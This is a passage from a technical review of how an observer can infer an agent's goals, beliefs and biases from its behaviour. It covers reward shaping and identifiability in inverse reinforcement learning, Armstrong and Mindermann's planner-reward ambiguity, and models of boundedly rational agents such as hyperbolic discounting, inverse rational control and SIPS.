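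PreDCA narrows the candidates to precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. Soto explains that these include the person who switched the AI on, but also a cat that could have gnawed through the power cable and distant aliens that could have invaded. Further tests are meant to pick out the user, for example by requiring that their actions affect the AI very quickly. These tests use information unrelated to how well a goal explains behaviour.

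The search relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel. It treats a program as running if the world would look different had the program given a different output. This makes PreDCA less purely behavioural than the original definition of goal-directed intelligence, because the observer needs to know which computations run inside the agent as well as what the agent does.

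The theory also restricts the goals an observer can attribute. It requires that running more computations never makes the world worse, so the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome. People can easily imagine worse outcomes, such as a world of nothing but suffering. Kosoy considers this the strongest objection to the theory and has not found a solution without strange philosophical consequences.

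## What stays unknown even with unlimited observations?

More data removes some of the uncertainty about an agent's goal. With enough observations, an observer will know the agent's policy, which is how often it takes each action in each situation. A goal is identifiable if the policy determines it, apart from differences that could never matter. Most goals are not identifiable in this sense. An observer who knows the entire policy may still be unable to choose between reward functions, to separate what the agent wants from what it believes, or to tell an agent that pursues its goal badly from one that pursues a different goal well.

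### Reward functions that give the same policy

Suppose the observer knows the environment and the planner, so that only the reward function is in doubt. *Potential shaping* changes the rewards without changing the policy. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and let

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) Φ(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The agent gains Φ(s) for acting in state s and loses the discounted Φ of the state it reaches next. On the following step it gains that amount back. Over a whole path everything cancels except the Φ of the starting state, which the agent gets whatever it does. Every action in state s therefore rises in value by the same Φ(s), and a planner that responds only to the gaps between actions returns the same policy as before. Perfect planners and Boltzmann planners are both of this kind.

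For example, an agent lives in two rooms and can either stay where it is or move to the other room. With γ = 0.9, Φ = 0 in the left room and Φ = −10 in the right room, shaping turns the rewards r into r′:

| Room and action | r | r′ | Q under r | Q under r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Left, move | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Right, stay | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Right, move | 0 | −10 | 8.1 | −1.9 |

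Under r, the agent is rewarded for being in the right room. Under r′, it gets no reward for being there, but it is rewarded for going there and penalized for leaving. Under both reward functions, the two actions differ in value by 0.9 in the left room and 1.9 in the right room, so a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 moves right with probability 0.71 and, once there, stays with probability 0.87.

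Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving, in 2002, that shaping is the only ambiguity for agents of this type. Two reward functions lead to the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ by some Φ. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for all the reward functions that fit a given policy π, for a Boltzmann planner that uses the "soft" values of maximum-entropy IRL. With β = 1 it is

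r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′).

For any choice of state values v(s), exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. In the two-room example, the policy supplies two independent numbers for four unknown rewards.

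A perfect planner's actions would reveal even less, since they show which action is best but not by how much. Noise in the agent's choices is therefore useful to the observer, provided the observer knows what kind of noise it is.

More recent papers extend the theorem. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves it for tasks of fixed length with very general, possibly continuous, states and actions, and adds that rewards can also take any value in situations the agent has no chance of reaching. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) lets the reward function change over time, which leaves a free number for every state at every step. It then chooses the simplest candidate, for instance the reward function that changes least often.

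If we set every v(s) to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. This is a version of the contrived goal from the last section, which rewards doing whatever the agent does. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that this reward still gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy, which cancels when we subtract one value from another. So an observer can work out how much better one policy is than another for the agent without learning the agent's reward function.

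### When the environment changes

Suppose someone locks the door between the two rooms from the left side, so that an agent in the left room that tries to move stays where it is. Under r, trying the door is worth no more than standing still. But r′ still gives a reward of 9 for "left, move", so a robot that had learned r′ would keep trying the locked door forever.

The error arises because the observer recorded the 9 as a reward for the action, when it was a reward for reaching the right room. In the old environment the action always led there. A table of rewards by state and action therefore incorporates the old transition probabilities. If the shaping term instead depends on the room the agent actually reaches, it remains harmless in the new environment, as long as γ is the same.

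*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for any true reward function there is another that no observation in the training environment can distinguish from it. This other function can take any values wherever a new environment's transitions differ from those in training. This matters because people often infer rewards to predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied. Economists estimated what car owners want under the existing tax and used the result to forecast the effects of a lower one, which past behaviour alone could not have shown.

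An observer can settle the ambiguity by assuming part of the answer. Economists often fix the reward of one action in each state, called an anchor action, and Kang shows that this determines all the other rewards. If the observer of the two rooms assumes that moving is worth 0 in either room, r satisfies the assumption and r′ does not, and the only Φ consistent with it is zero. But if moving is tiring, the method returns a wrong reward function that fits the policy perfectly. The observer can't detect the mistake from the policy, because every policy fits some reward function that satisfies the assumption.

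In the two rooms, assuming that rewards depend only on the state would leave only a constant undetermined, because staying and moving lead to different rooms and any difference in Φ between them would affect behaviour. But the assumption also implies that the gap between staying and moving is the same size in both rooms. The observed gaps are 0.9 and 1.9, so the observer would discover that the assumption is false here.

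### Watching the agent in more than one environment

Shaping trades immediate reward against future value, so an observer can detect it by watching the agent when it weighs the future differently. Suppose the agent in the two rooms keeps its reward function but becomes less patient, so that γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Under r, the advantage of moving right shrinks from 0.9 to 0.5, and the agent moves right with probability 0.62. Under r′, the advantage grows to 4.5, and the probability is 0.99. An observer could therefore tell r from r′ by recording how often the less patient agent moves right.

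Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount factors, are enough to determine the reward function up to a constant, provided they differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. The two cases fail to identify the reward if shaping by some Φ in the first and by some Ψ in the second can produce the same altered reward function. For the two rooms, with γ = 0.9 and then 0.5, this would require

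Φ(s) − 0.9 Φ(s′) = Ψ(s) − 0.5 Ψ(s′)

for each room s and each room s′ that the agent can go to from it. Staying put gives 0.1 Φ(s) = 0.5 Ψ(s), so Ψ is a fifth of Φ in both rooms. Putting this into the equation for moving gives 0.8 Φ(left) = 0.8 Φ(right). Φ is therefore constant, and adding a constant to every reward changes no decision.

The observations can come from different agents. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies several experts in different environments, but its argument requires them all to share one reward function, so it would not apply to two people with different tastes.

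A deadline can replace the second environment. On the last step the future no longer matters, so an agent with reward r in the left room is indifferent between staying and moving, while an agent with r′ almost always moves. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour up to a deadline can identify the reward function up to a constant, if the observer knows what the final state is worth and the agent's possible routes are varied enough. The proof also assumes that the reward function stays the same throughout. If it can change at every step, as Shehab and colleagues allow, an agent that moves on the last step may do so only because moving has become more rewarding.

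An observer can learn more about an agent's rewards in some environments than in others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds whose rewards depend on the same features but which have different layouts. Rewards learned in the first work in both, but rewards learned in the second can fail in the first, because the second layout never forces the agent to reveal how it weighs some of the features. Even two suitable environments may be of little practical use if they are nearly alike. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies can then become large errors in the rewards.

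When the observer has only one environment, a rationalising search returns the whole family of shaped reward functions, a feasible reward set with one free number per state. Inverse planning gives every member of the family the same likelihood, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior, however long the observer watches. If the prior gives small rewards higher probability, r stays more probable than r′ after any number of steps. The single reward function that many programs return may therefore depend more on the prior than on the agent's behaviour.

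### Beliefs and desires that give the same choices

Economists have traditionally measured beliefs through bets. Someone who will pay up to 30 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains seems to think the chance of rain is 30 per cent. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, explains why this method can fail. A man is paralysed by a neurological illness, and his wife privately thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year. She would value extra money more if he recovered, because they could spend it together.

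Suppose each pound is worth three times as much to her if he recovers. A bet that pays x pounds if he does and y pounds if he doesn't is worth

0.1 × 3 × x + 0.9 × 1 × y = 0.3x + 0.9y.

Someone who thought recovery 25 per cent likely, and valued money equally in both cases, would value the bet at 0.25x + 0.75y. This formula is the first divided by 1.2, so the two people rank all bets on his recovery the same way. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) shows that, with two outcomes, any belief the observer proposes can fit all the choices if the agent's utilities are rescaled to match. Watching the wife's bets as news arrives doesn't help either, because a good test result multiplies the odds of recovery by the same factor under both accounts, and the two people go on betting alike.

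Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Leonard Savage, whose theory derives beliefs from choices. Savage replied that it was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Some theorists think it hardly matters, because both accounts predict the same bets. Tsakas answers that people often want the belief itself. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants to know what the expert thinks will happen, not which bets the expert would take.

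The corridor contains a milder form of the problem, since a B worth 10 with a 0.5 chance of being open and a B worth 8 with a 0.7 chance explained the detour equally well. Here the observer can intervene, for example by putting up a sign in cell 2 showing that B is open. If the agent believes the sign, those chances no longer matter, and stepping right is worth 5 more than stepping left if B is worth 10, but only 3 more if B is worth 8.

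Another option is to leave the agent's beliefs alone and make shop A worth 2 more. An agent that goes straight to A is certain to get this bonus, but an agent that checks B first gets it only if B is shut. The bonus therefore reduces the advantage of checking by 2 times the chance that B is open. The advantage falls from 1.5 for both agents to 0.5 for the one that gives B a 0.5 chance of being open, and to 0.1 for the other. With β = 1, their probabilities of stepping right fall from 0.82 to 0.62 and 0.52 respectively.

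These interventions work because, in the model, shop A and each step are assumed to be worth the same to the agent whether B is open or shut, so the observer can use them as a common unit. Money can't serve as that unit for the wife, because its value to her depends on whether her husband recovers. Telling her for certain that he will recover would show how she chooses between sums of money in that case, but not how she compares them with money if he doesn't recover.

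Tsakas's solution is to ask her about a "proxy", something she has no stake in once she knows how her husband is. Suppose he enters a drug trial, and she learns that he has a 50 per cent chance of getting a placebo. If he recovers, she won't care whether he took the drug or the placebo, and the same is true if he doesn't. Bets on the placebo that count only if he recovers therefore reveal her beliefs accurately, and so do bets that count only if he doesn't.

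Suppose these bets show that she would think the placebo 20 per cent likely given recovery and 60 per cent likely otherwise. Her overall probability of recovery in the trial, P, must satisfy

0.2 P + 0.6 (1 − P) = 0.5,

so P = 0.25. The probability of recovery with the placebo is then 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.1, which is her original belief. The rival account, with a belief of 25 per cent, fits the same answers only if she thinks the chance of a placebo is 40 per cent, and she has been told that it is 50. It is this known probability that settles the question. If no trial is available, Tsakas suggests telling her that a doctor predicts recovery but has a 50 per cent chance of being a charlatan. The method still assumes that she has no stake in the proxy, that she believes what she is told and, in its basic form, that she updates by Bayes' rule.

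Without extra evidence, a search for beliefs and desires that make the actions rational returns every pair along the trade-off, and the probabilities the agent might assign may range from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Inverse planning can locate the trade-off precisely, but the prior alone determines where along it the posterior is concentrated. Assuming that money is worth the same in every outcome amounts to using a prior that puts all its weight on one point of the trade-off.

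### An unknown planner

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns its beliefs and desires into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where p is the planner and R is the reward function. The pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. To model unlimited data, they assume that the observer knows π and the environment completely.

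Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner returns that policy whatever the reward. Similarly, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce that policy. Each proof takes one line. They compare the result to Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

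The consequences for a machine built to help a person can be severe. Its regret is the amount by which its policy falls short of the best possible under the person's true reward function. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, in a closely related setting, that for any policy the machine chooses, some reward function makes its regret at least half the greatest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap between the best and the worst that any policy can do, and let −R be its negative. That gap is the greatest possible regret. The machine's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap, so at least one of them must be half the gap or more, and the person's behaviour rules out neither R nor −R.

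Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd pairs are also short to describe. The table applies these pairs to a chess player who tries to win but sometimes blunders.

| Planner | Reward function | Resulting account of the player |
|---|---|---|
| p, skilled but fallible | R, for winning | Wants to win and sometimes blunders |
| Makes these moves whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
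| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the player would make, 0 for others | Wants to make exactly these moves |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move the player would make, 0 for others | Hates these moves and always makes them |
| −p, which treats any reward as p would treat its negative | −R, for losing | Wants to lose and is very bad at it |

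All five pairs provably produce the same moves. The middle three are the "degenerate" pairs, and the last is the reversed pair. Watching the player in more environments can't rule out the reversed pair, because it always makes the same predictions as the original.

The claims about simplicity depend on the language used to measure description complexity. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair needs little more than the policy and a short instruction. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "c-reasonable" if turning any compatible pair into a degenerate or reversed one adds at most c bits. They prove that in such a language, the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair, and the reversed pair is within c bits of the original.

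The proofs are valid, but they depend heavily on the definition of a reasonable language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest possible code and everything else has very long code. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the constructions use only basic operations, such as changing a sign or looping through the actions to find the best, which any ordinary programming language can express briefly. That seems right, although no theorem establishes which languages are reasonable.

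They also need the true pair to be more complex than the degenerate ones, which they only conjecture. They argue that a faithful account of a person has to specify each bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational, and may change their minds when someone argues with them. A decomposition that matches human judgement would have to settle all these questions, and the policy alone does not contain the answers.

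Suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits, c is 20, and the true pair takes 1,200 bits. A prior that halves with each extra bit makes the degenerate pairs roughly 2^180 times as probable as the true one. If the conjecture is false and the true pair is itself the simplest, the prior may favour it over each degenerate pair, but by a factor of at most 2^20, or about a million. The reversed pair is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true, because its probability is within a factor of 2^20 of the true pair's and no observation can change the ratio between them.

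A rationalising search that can vary the planner therefore returns every possible reward function. Inverse planning needs a prior over planners, because the likelihood of a reward function is an average over planners, weighted by that prior. Observing the complete policy rules out every pair of planner and reward function that doesn't produce it, but the relative probabilities of the remaining pairs depend only on the prior.

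### What can be added

Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible, because people regularly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour. The paper calls these *normative assumptions*, because they include standards for what counts as approximately rational. Armstrong and Mindermann hope to find a small set of them that would let a machine infer the rest from data.

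Some such assumptions look fairly weak. Kosoy's rule, described in the last section, assumes that an agent is good at getting what it wants. The chess player's moves are much better than random at winning and much worse than random at losing, so the rule excludes the reversed pair, which has losing as its goal. Competence is still an assumption about the planner, and Kosoy's conjecture that an intelligent enough agent has a well-defined goal also depends on it.

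Restricting the planners directly is more common. If the only planner allowed is a Boltzmann planner with a known β, the reversed pair and the indifferent planner are ruled out, and only shaping remains. Other researchers allow a short list of specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or overvaluing immediate rewards, and infer the biases and the preferences together. One could also treat apparent biases as the best use of limited computing power. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. All these restrictions exclude planners, so the inferred preferences are only as reliable as the choice of which planners to allow.

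Evidence beyond the policy can also rule out some explanations of behaviour. Someone who opened up a chess program and found that it searched through future positions and scored each one would have good reason to reject the idea that it wants nothing. But choosing the position with the highest score is the same as choosing the one with the lowest score after every sign is flipped. We still need the convention that agents pursue what they value to conclude that the program wants the score rather than its negative. That convention is easy to accept, but inspecting the code can't establish it.

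When people say what they want, their answer is one more action, and it is evidence about their desires only if they know their own minds and report them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Even so, an observer learns more by trusting the answers somewhat than by not trusting them at all. If people are unlikely to lie about everything, fewer planners can believably explain a policy that includes speech.

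## What if the agent makes mistakes or misunderstands its situation?

Behaviour alone can't reveal how an agent turns its goals into actions, so an observer has to make assumptions about this, and most methods assume that the agent's mistakes are random. Random mistakes average out over many observations, but many human mistakes don't. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

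Suppose an observer considers only two hypotheses: smoking a cigarette gives the person one unit of utility more than abstaining, or one unit less. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 smokes with probability 0.73 in the first case and 0.27 in the second, so each cigarette multiplies the odds that the person prefers smoking by about 2.7. Ten cigarettes multiply them by about 22,000. A lower β slows this down but doesn't reverse it, because a Boltzmann-rational agent never picks the worse of two options more than half the time. Someone who gives in to temptation on most days will therefore appear to prefer giving in.

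### Giving in to temptation

Evans and colleagues replace the random planner with one that discounts the future hyperbolically. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how impatient the agent is. Such an agent may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then switch to the $100 on day 30. This reversal can't happen with the discounting in a standard MDP, which keeps the relative value of two rewards a day apart the same however far off they are.

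In their main example, Alice is looking for somewhere to eat. She sets out along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, comes to a doughnut shop on the way, and eats there instead. Another branch of the same doughnut shop was slightly closer to where she started, so her route is inefficient whichever food she prefers.

Discounting explains this if, for example, k = 1 and Alice values a doughnut at 10 and the café at 19. At the start, the near branch is 5 steps away, the far branch 6 and the café 8. The discounted values are then 10/6 ≈ 1.7 for the near branch, 10/7 ≈ 1.4 for the far branch and 19/9 ≈ 2.1 for the café, so she heads for the café. When she is 1 step from the far branch, the café is still 3 steps away. The doughnut's discounted value is now 10/2 = 5 and the café's is 19/4 = 4.75, so she goes in for the doughnut.

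Evans and colleagues call Alice "naive" because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. A "sophisticated" agent, Beth, has similar preferences but knows what will happen if she passes the doughnut shop, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids it. If this route is 10 steps long, the café is worth 19/11 = 1.73 to her at the start, still slightly more than the near branch.

The observer must infer all this from the path. Evans and colleagues describe an agent by its utilities, its beliefs about which restaurants are open, its discount rate k, its level of random noise, and whether it is naive, sophisticated or time-consistent. They give each a uniform prior and apply Bayes' rule to every combination on a grid. Alice's path then suggests either that she is very erratic or that she is naive and values the café more than the doughnut, but not by too much. With the distances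 above, the café has to be worth between 15 and 20. Below 15 she would have gone straight to the near branch, and above 20 she would have resisted the doughnut.

A false belief could explain the behaviour instead. Beth's longer route also passes a noodle shop. Suppose the shop is shut, but the observer isn't sure Beth knew that. She may have taken the route because she wanted noodles and thought the shop was open.

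Evans and colleagues compared the model with people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 participants had already seen the agent walk directly to the café twice, and knew it was well informed. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second, 71 participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model also gave temptation less weight than these explanations, because temptation explains the paths only for a narrow range of utilities.

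In the third experiment, the agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking Beth's route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, while a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 participants, 27 (54 per cent) chose the café. This is too close to an even split to confirm the model's answer, but it suggests that many people don't just count visits. Because the agents were invented, the experiments could only test whether the model's inferences match people's, not whether either are correct.

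### Acting sensibly on a false picture of the world

Some mistakes come from misunderstanding the task. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) assumes that the agent acts almost optimally for the task as it understands it, which may differ from the actual task. The observer looks for the misunderstandings and preferences that together best explain what the agent does.

They tested this on a simulated animal that forages from two boxes. Food appears and vanishes at random in each box, and a colour on the box gives an unreliable hint of whether it contains food. The animal can travel between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest in the middle. It gets a reward of 1 for food and 0.2 for each moment of rest, and loses 0.3 for each button press and 0.2 for each move.

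Wu and colleagues gave the animal wrong beliefs about the boxes. In the first box, for instance, food appears at a rate of 0.15 per step, but the animal believes the rate is 0.2. It therefore expects this box to refill 5 steps after being emptied, on average, when the true average is nearly 7. It is also slightly wrong about how fast food vanishes and what the colours mean.

The observer knows the structure of the task, sees the same colours as the animal and records its actions, but doesn't know its beliefs or costs. The method works as follows:

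1. Guess a set of parameters, covering the rates the animal believes in, the meaning it gives to the colours, and its costs and rewards.
2. Solve the POMDP that these parameters define, which gives a policy for every belief the animal might hold.
3. Use the recorded colours and actions to work out how probable each belief was at each step.
4. Adjust the parameters to make the record more probable, and go back to step 2 until the likelihood stops rising.

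Step 4 needs the action probabilities to change smoothly with the parameters, but an exactly optimal policy jumps from one action to another. Wu and colleagues therefore add a little Boltzmann noise to the policy.

After 5,000 time steps, the estimates were close to the true parameters but not equal to them. The estimated animal was more optimistic about finding food than the original, but a higher estimated cost for pressing the button offset this optimism. A new simulated animal with the estimated parameters behaved almost exactly like the original. This is the same trade-off between belief and desire, although Wu and colleagues note that more data should reduce the error in this case.

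In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) extend the method to continuous movement. Their agent has to reach a "firefly" that flashes and disappears, steering by a noisy sense of its own motion. Solving the task again for every guess at the agent's parameters would take too long, so they first train a neural network to act well for any parameters in a given range. They then search that range for the parameters that make the observed movements most likely. The method recovered the parameters of simulated agents to within the error expected from the limited data.

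Inverse rational control combines the two approaches. Each candidate is a set of beliefs and rewards under which the agent acts optimally, or nearly so, as in a rationalising search, but the method ranks the candidates by likelihood, as in inverse planning. The best fit is therefore rational "by construction", as Daptardar and colleagues point out. If an animal pressed the button out of habit, the method would still assign it beliefs and rewards that justified pressing it. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit to real data wouldn't prove that the animal belongs to their class of models. Both papers used simulated agents that did belong to it, so the results show that the method can recover the parameters when that assumption is true.

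### Planning only a few steps ahead

An agent can also want the right thing, understand its situation and still fail, because planning is hard. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans a little, acts, and then plans again. The agent sets a random limit on how much it will search, then searches possible futures with a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm that favours states which seem to lie on a short route to the goal. When it reaches the limit, it follows its unfinished plan to a promising state. It plans again when it gets there, or earlier if something unexpected happens.

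The randomness here is in the planning, so a single bad plan can explain a long run of bad steps. Suppose an agent walks five steps down a corridor away from its goal before turning round. If a Boltzmann planner takes each wrong step with probability 0.12, the chance of all five is about 1 in 40,000, whereas the chance is 1 in 10 if the agent makes this bad plan one time in ten and then follows it.

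To infer the goal, the observer runs an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). It keeps a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and the plan that an agent with that goal might have made so far. When the agent acts, the algorithm

- extends the plans that have run out, leaving the others alone;
- gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted what the agent did;
- replaces hypotheses that have become very improbable with copies of better ones.

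The observer can also give a hypothesis a new goal, or revise the hypothesis's plan from around the point where its predictions went wrong. The observer never has to solve the whole problem for every goal, because the hypothetical agents don't solve it either.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on mazes in which three gems lie behind locked doors and each key works only once. In one maze, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without realising that it needs two other keys to get there, and so can never reach the gem. SIPS's inference about the goal is uncertain when the agent picks up the first key. SIPS rules out the red gem when the agent walks past that gem's door, and infers that the goal is the blue gem when the agent opens the wrong door.

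They also asked eight people to infer the goals in ten mazes, six of which showed inefficient or failed plans. The correlation with the average human judgement was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with a Boltzmann planner. In one maze the agent turned back to fetch a second key, and most participants then ruled out the yellow gem as its goal. The Boltzmann model kept favouring the yellow gem because it assumes agents are fairly likely to undo their own steps by mistake.

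SIPS also did better than Bayesian IRL at finding the true goal in most of the tests, though partly for computational reasons. In a maze with three possible gems, SIPS ranked the right one highest 74 per cent of the time after three quarters of the path, while ordinary Bayesian IRL never rose above the 33 per cent expected by chance. The maze has about 100,000 states, and Bayesian IRL couldn't finish solving it. A version that knew in advance which states the agent would visit reached 80 per cent, although SIPS did much better early in the path. On a taxi problem with only 125 states, ordinary Bayesian IRL was more accurate than SIPS by the later stages.

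The agents in most of these tests planned just as SIPS assumes. When five people played instead, SIPS ranked the right goal highest 79 per cent of the time in the gem mazes and 73 per cent in a game of spelling words with blocks. This suggests that SIPS can still infer goals when its model of the planner is somewhat wrong, at least when the list of goals is short.

### Inferring how much an agent thinks

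Zhi-Xuan and colleagues choose the distribution of search budgets in advance. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer it from behaviour along with the goal. They imagine an agent that goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find. In another maze, the path to the orange star is just as short but harder to work out, and the agent goes to the blue star. A Boltzmann planner can't explain the change, because its choices depend on each action's true value, not on how hard that value is to work out. An agent that searches only a few moves ahead would behave this way. An observer who knew that the agent's search was limited could help by giving it a hint.

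The likelihood of an action is now an average over possible budgets, weighted by how probable each budget is. Running the planner separately for each budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use "anytime" algorithms, which can stop at any moment and still give an answer. One long run therefore also gives the answers for all the shorter budgets.

In simulated mazes with five exits, the method predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model, and recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly. This was a favourable test, because Jacob and colleagues generated the agents from their own model.

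With people the gain in prediction was small. In about 75,000 moves from human chess games, the method predicted 44.2 per cent of moves when it fitted budgets by player rating. A rival method that varied how far the search departed from a player's habits predicted 43.8 per cent, and a model with no search predicted 42.1 per cent. The fitted budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move, as expected if they measure how much a player thinks. But the chess model was built on the assumption that players want to win, so this experiment gives little evidence about whether budgets help an observer infer an unknown goal.

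### What a rationalising search finds in the same behaviour

An exact rationalising search cannot represent an agent's mistakes. If the two doughnut branches are equally good and Alice is well informed, no preference makes her path optimal, and the search returns an empty set. It also returns an empty set for the agent with the two stars because, as Jacob and colleagues note, no pair of rewards for the stars makes all its routes optimal. The empty set at least signals a problem, as it did in the corridor.

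The observer can allow more candidate explanations until some fit, but the true one may not be among those added. An observer who allows the two branches to differ in value will conclude that Alice prefers the far one. An observer who allows her to be misinformed may conclude that she thought the near one was shut. Some of Evans and colleagues' participants also gave these explanations, which are reasonable guesses about one lunch. The explanations become less believable if Alice gives in to every temptation she passes, because the observer has to assume a new preference or false belief each time.

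Other mistakes go unnoticed because the search still finds a goal that fits the behaviour. The smoker's behaviour is optimal for someone who likes smoking, so the search returns that goal. If the smoker also buys nicotine patches, the search can explain this by adding a liking for patches. When the agent in the maze wastes its key on a door, the search has to reject the blue gem as the goal, since an agent that wanted the gem and planned perfectly would have kept the key. It could still accept another goal, such as opening that door.

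Allowing for some error, as Kim and colleagues do for each demonstrator, can bring the true goal back into the set of candidate goals. But the allowance has to be at least as large as the agent's loss from its mistake, so it also lets in every other goal under which the agent did no worse.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) considers an observer who has unlimited data, assumes the agent is optimal, and wants a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. It proves that the observer will fail if the optimality assumption is wrong at all. If the agent's choices differ from the optimal ones in even one state, any reward function that makes exactly those choices optimal must have different optimal policies from the true one.

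### When the observer assumes the wrong planner

Every method in this section replaces one assumed planner with another. The new one will also be wrong, and how much that matters depends on the kind of error.

Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann observer is safer than one who assumes optimality. With unlimited data, the Boltzmann observer will find the right optimal policies whatever the exact pattern of the agent's mistakes, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The smoker fails this condition, as does anyone else who gives in more often than not. To rank all the other policies correctly too, the observer can be wrong only about the value of β.

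*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which an observer inferred the rewards of agents with various biases. The inferences were far less accurate when the observer wrongly assumed that an agent was Boltzmann-rational than when it knew the agent's bias. In one example, a short-sighted agent walks towards a reward at the bottom of a grid because it can't see as far as the reward at the top. An observer that assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. When the observer knows the bias, an irrational agent's behaviour can even reveal more about its rewards than an optimal agent's would.

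An observer may also be wrong about which options the agent had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper chooses between two packages but has no real way to evaluate the cheaper one, and so buys the other. A robot that doesn't realise this will conclude that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot wrongly believes that the chosen option was the worst available, and its estimate of the reward moves towards the opposite of the true one.

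These misunderstandings are large, but small ones can also lead to a badly wrong reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. It proves that if a planner's policy changes continuously with the reward, as a Boltzmann planner's does, two reward functions can be almost as far apart as possible and still produce almost the same policy. A tiny error in the policy can therefore lead us to infer a reward function that ranks policies in almost the opposite order from the true one.

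For example, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 that values going left 0.001 more than going right will go left with probability 0.50025. If it values going left 0.001 less, the probability is 0.49975. An observer whose estimate of the probability is off by 0.0005 could therefore get the preference backwards. The measure counts this as the largest possible error, although the agent hardly cares which way it goes. This particular danger disappears if the observer knows the agent has strong preferences.

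More surprisingly, they prove that if the observer's discount factor γ is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true reward, where 0.5 is roughly the distance between two unrelated reward functions. The same applies to any error in the transition probabilities.

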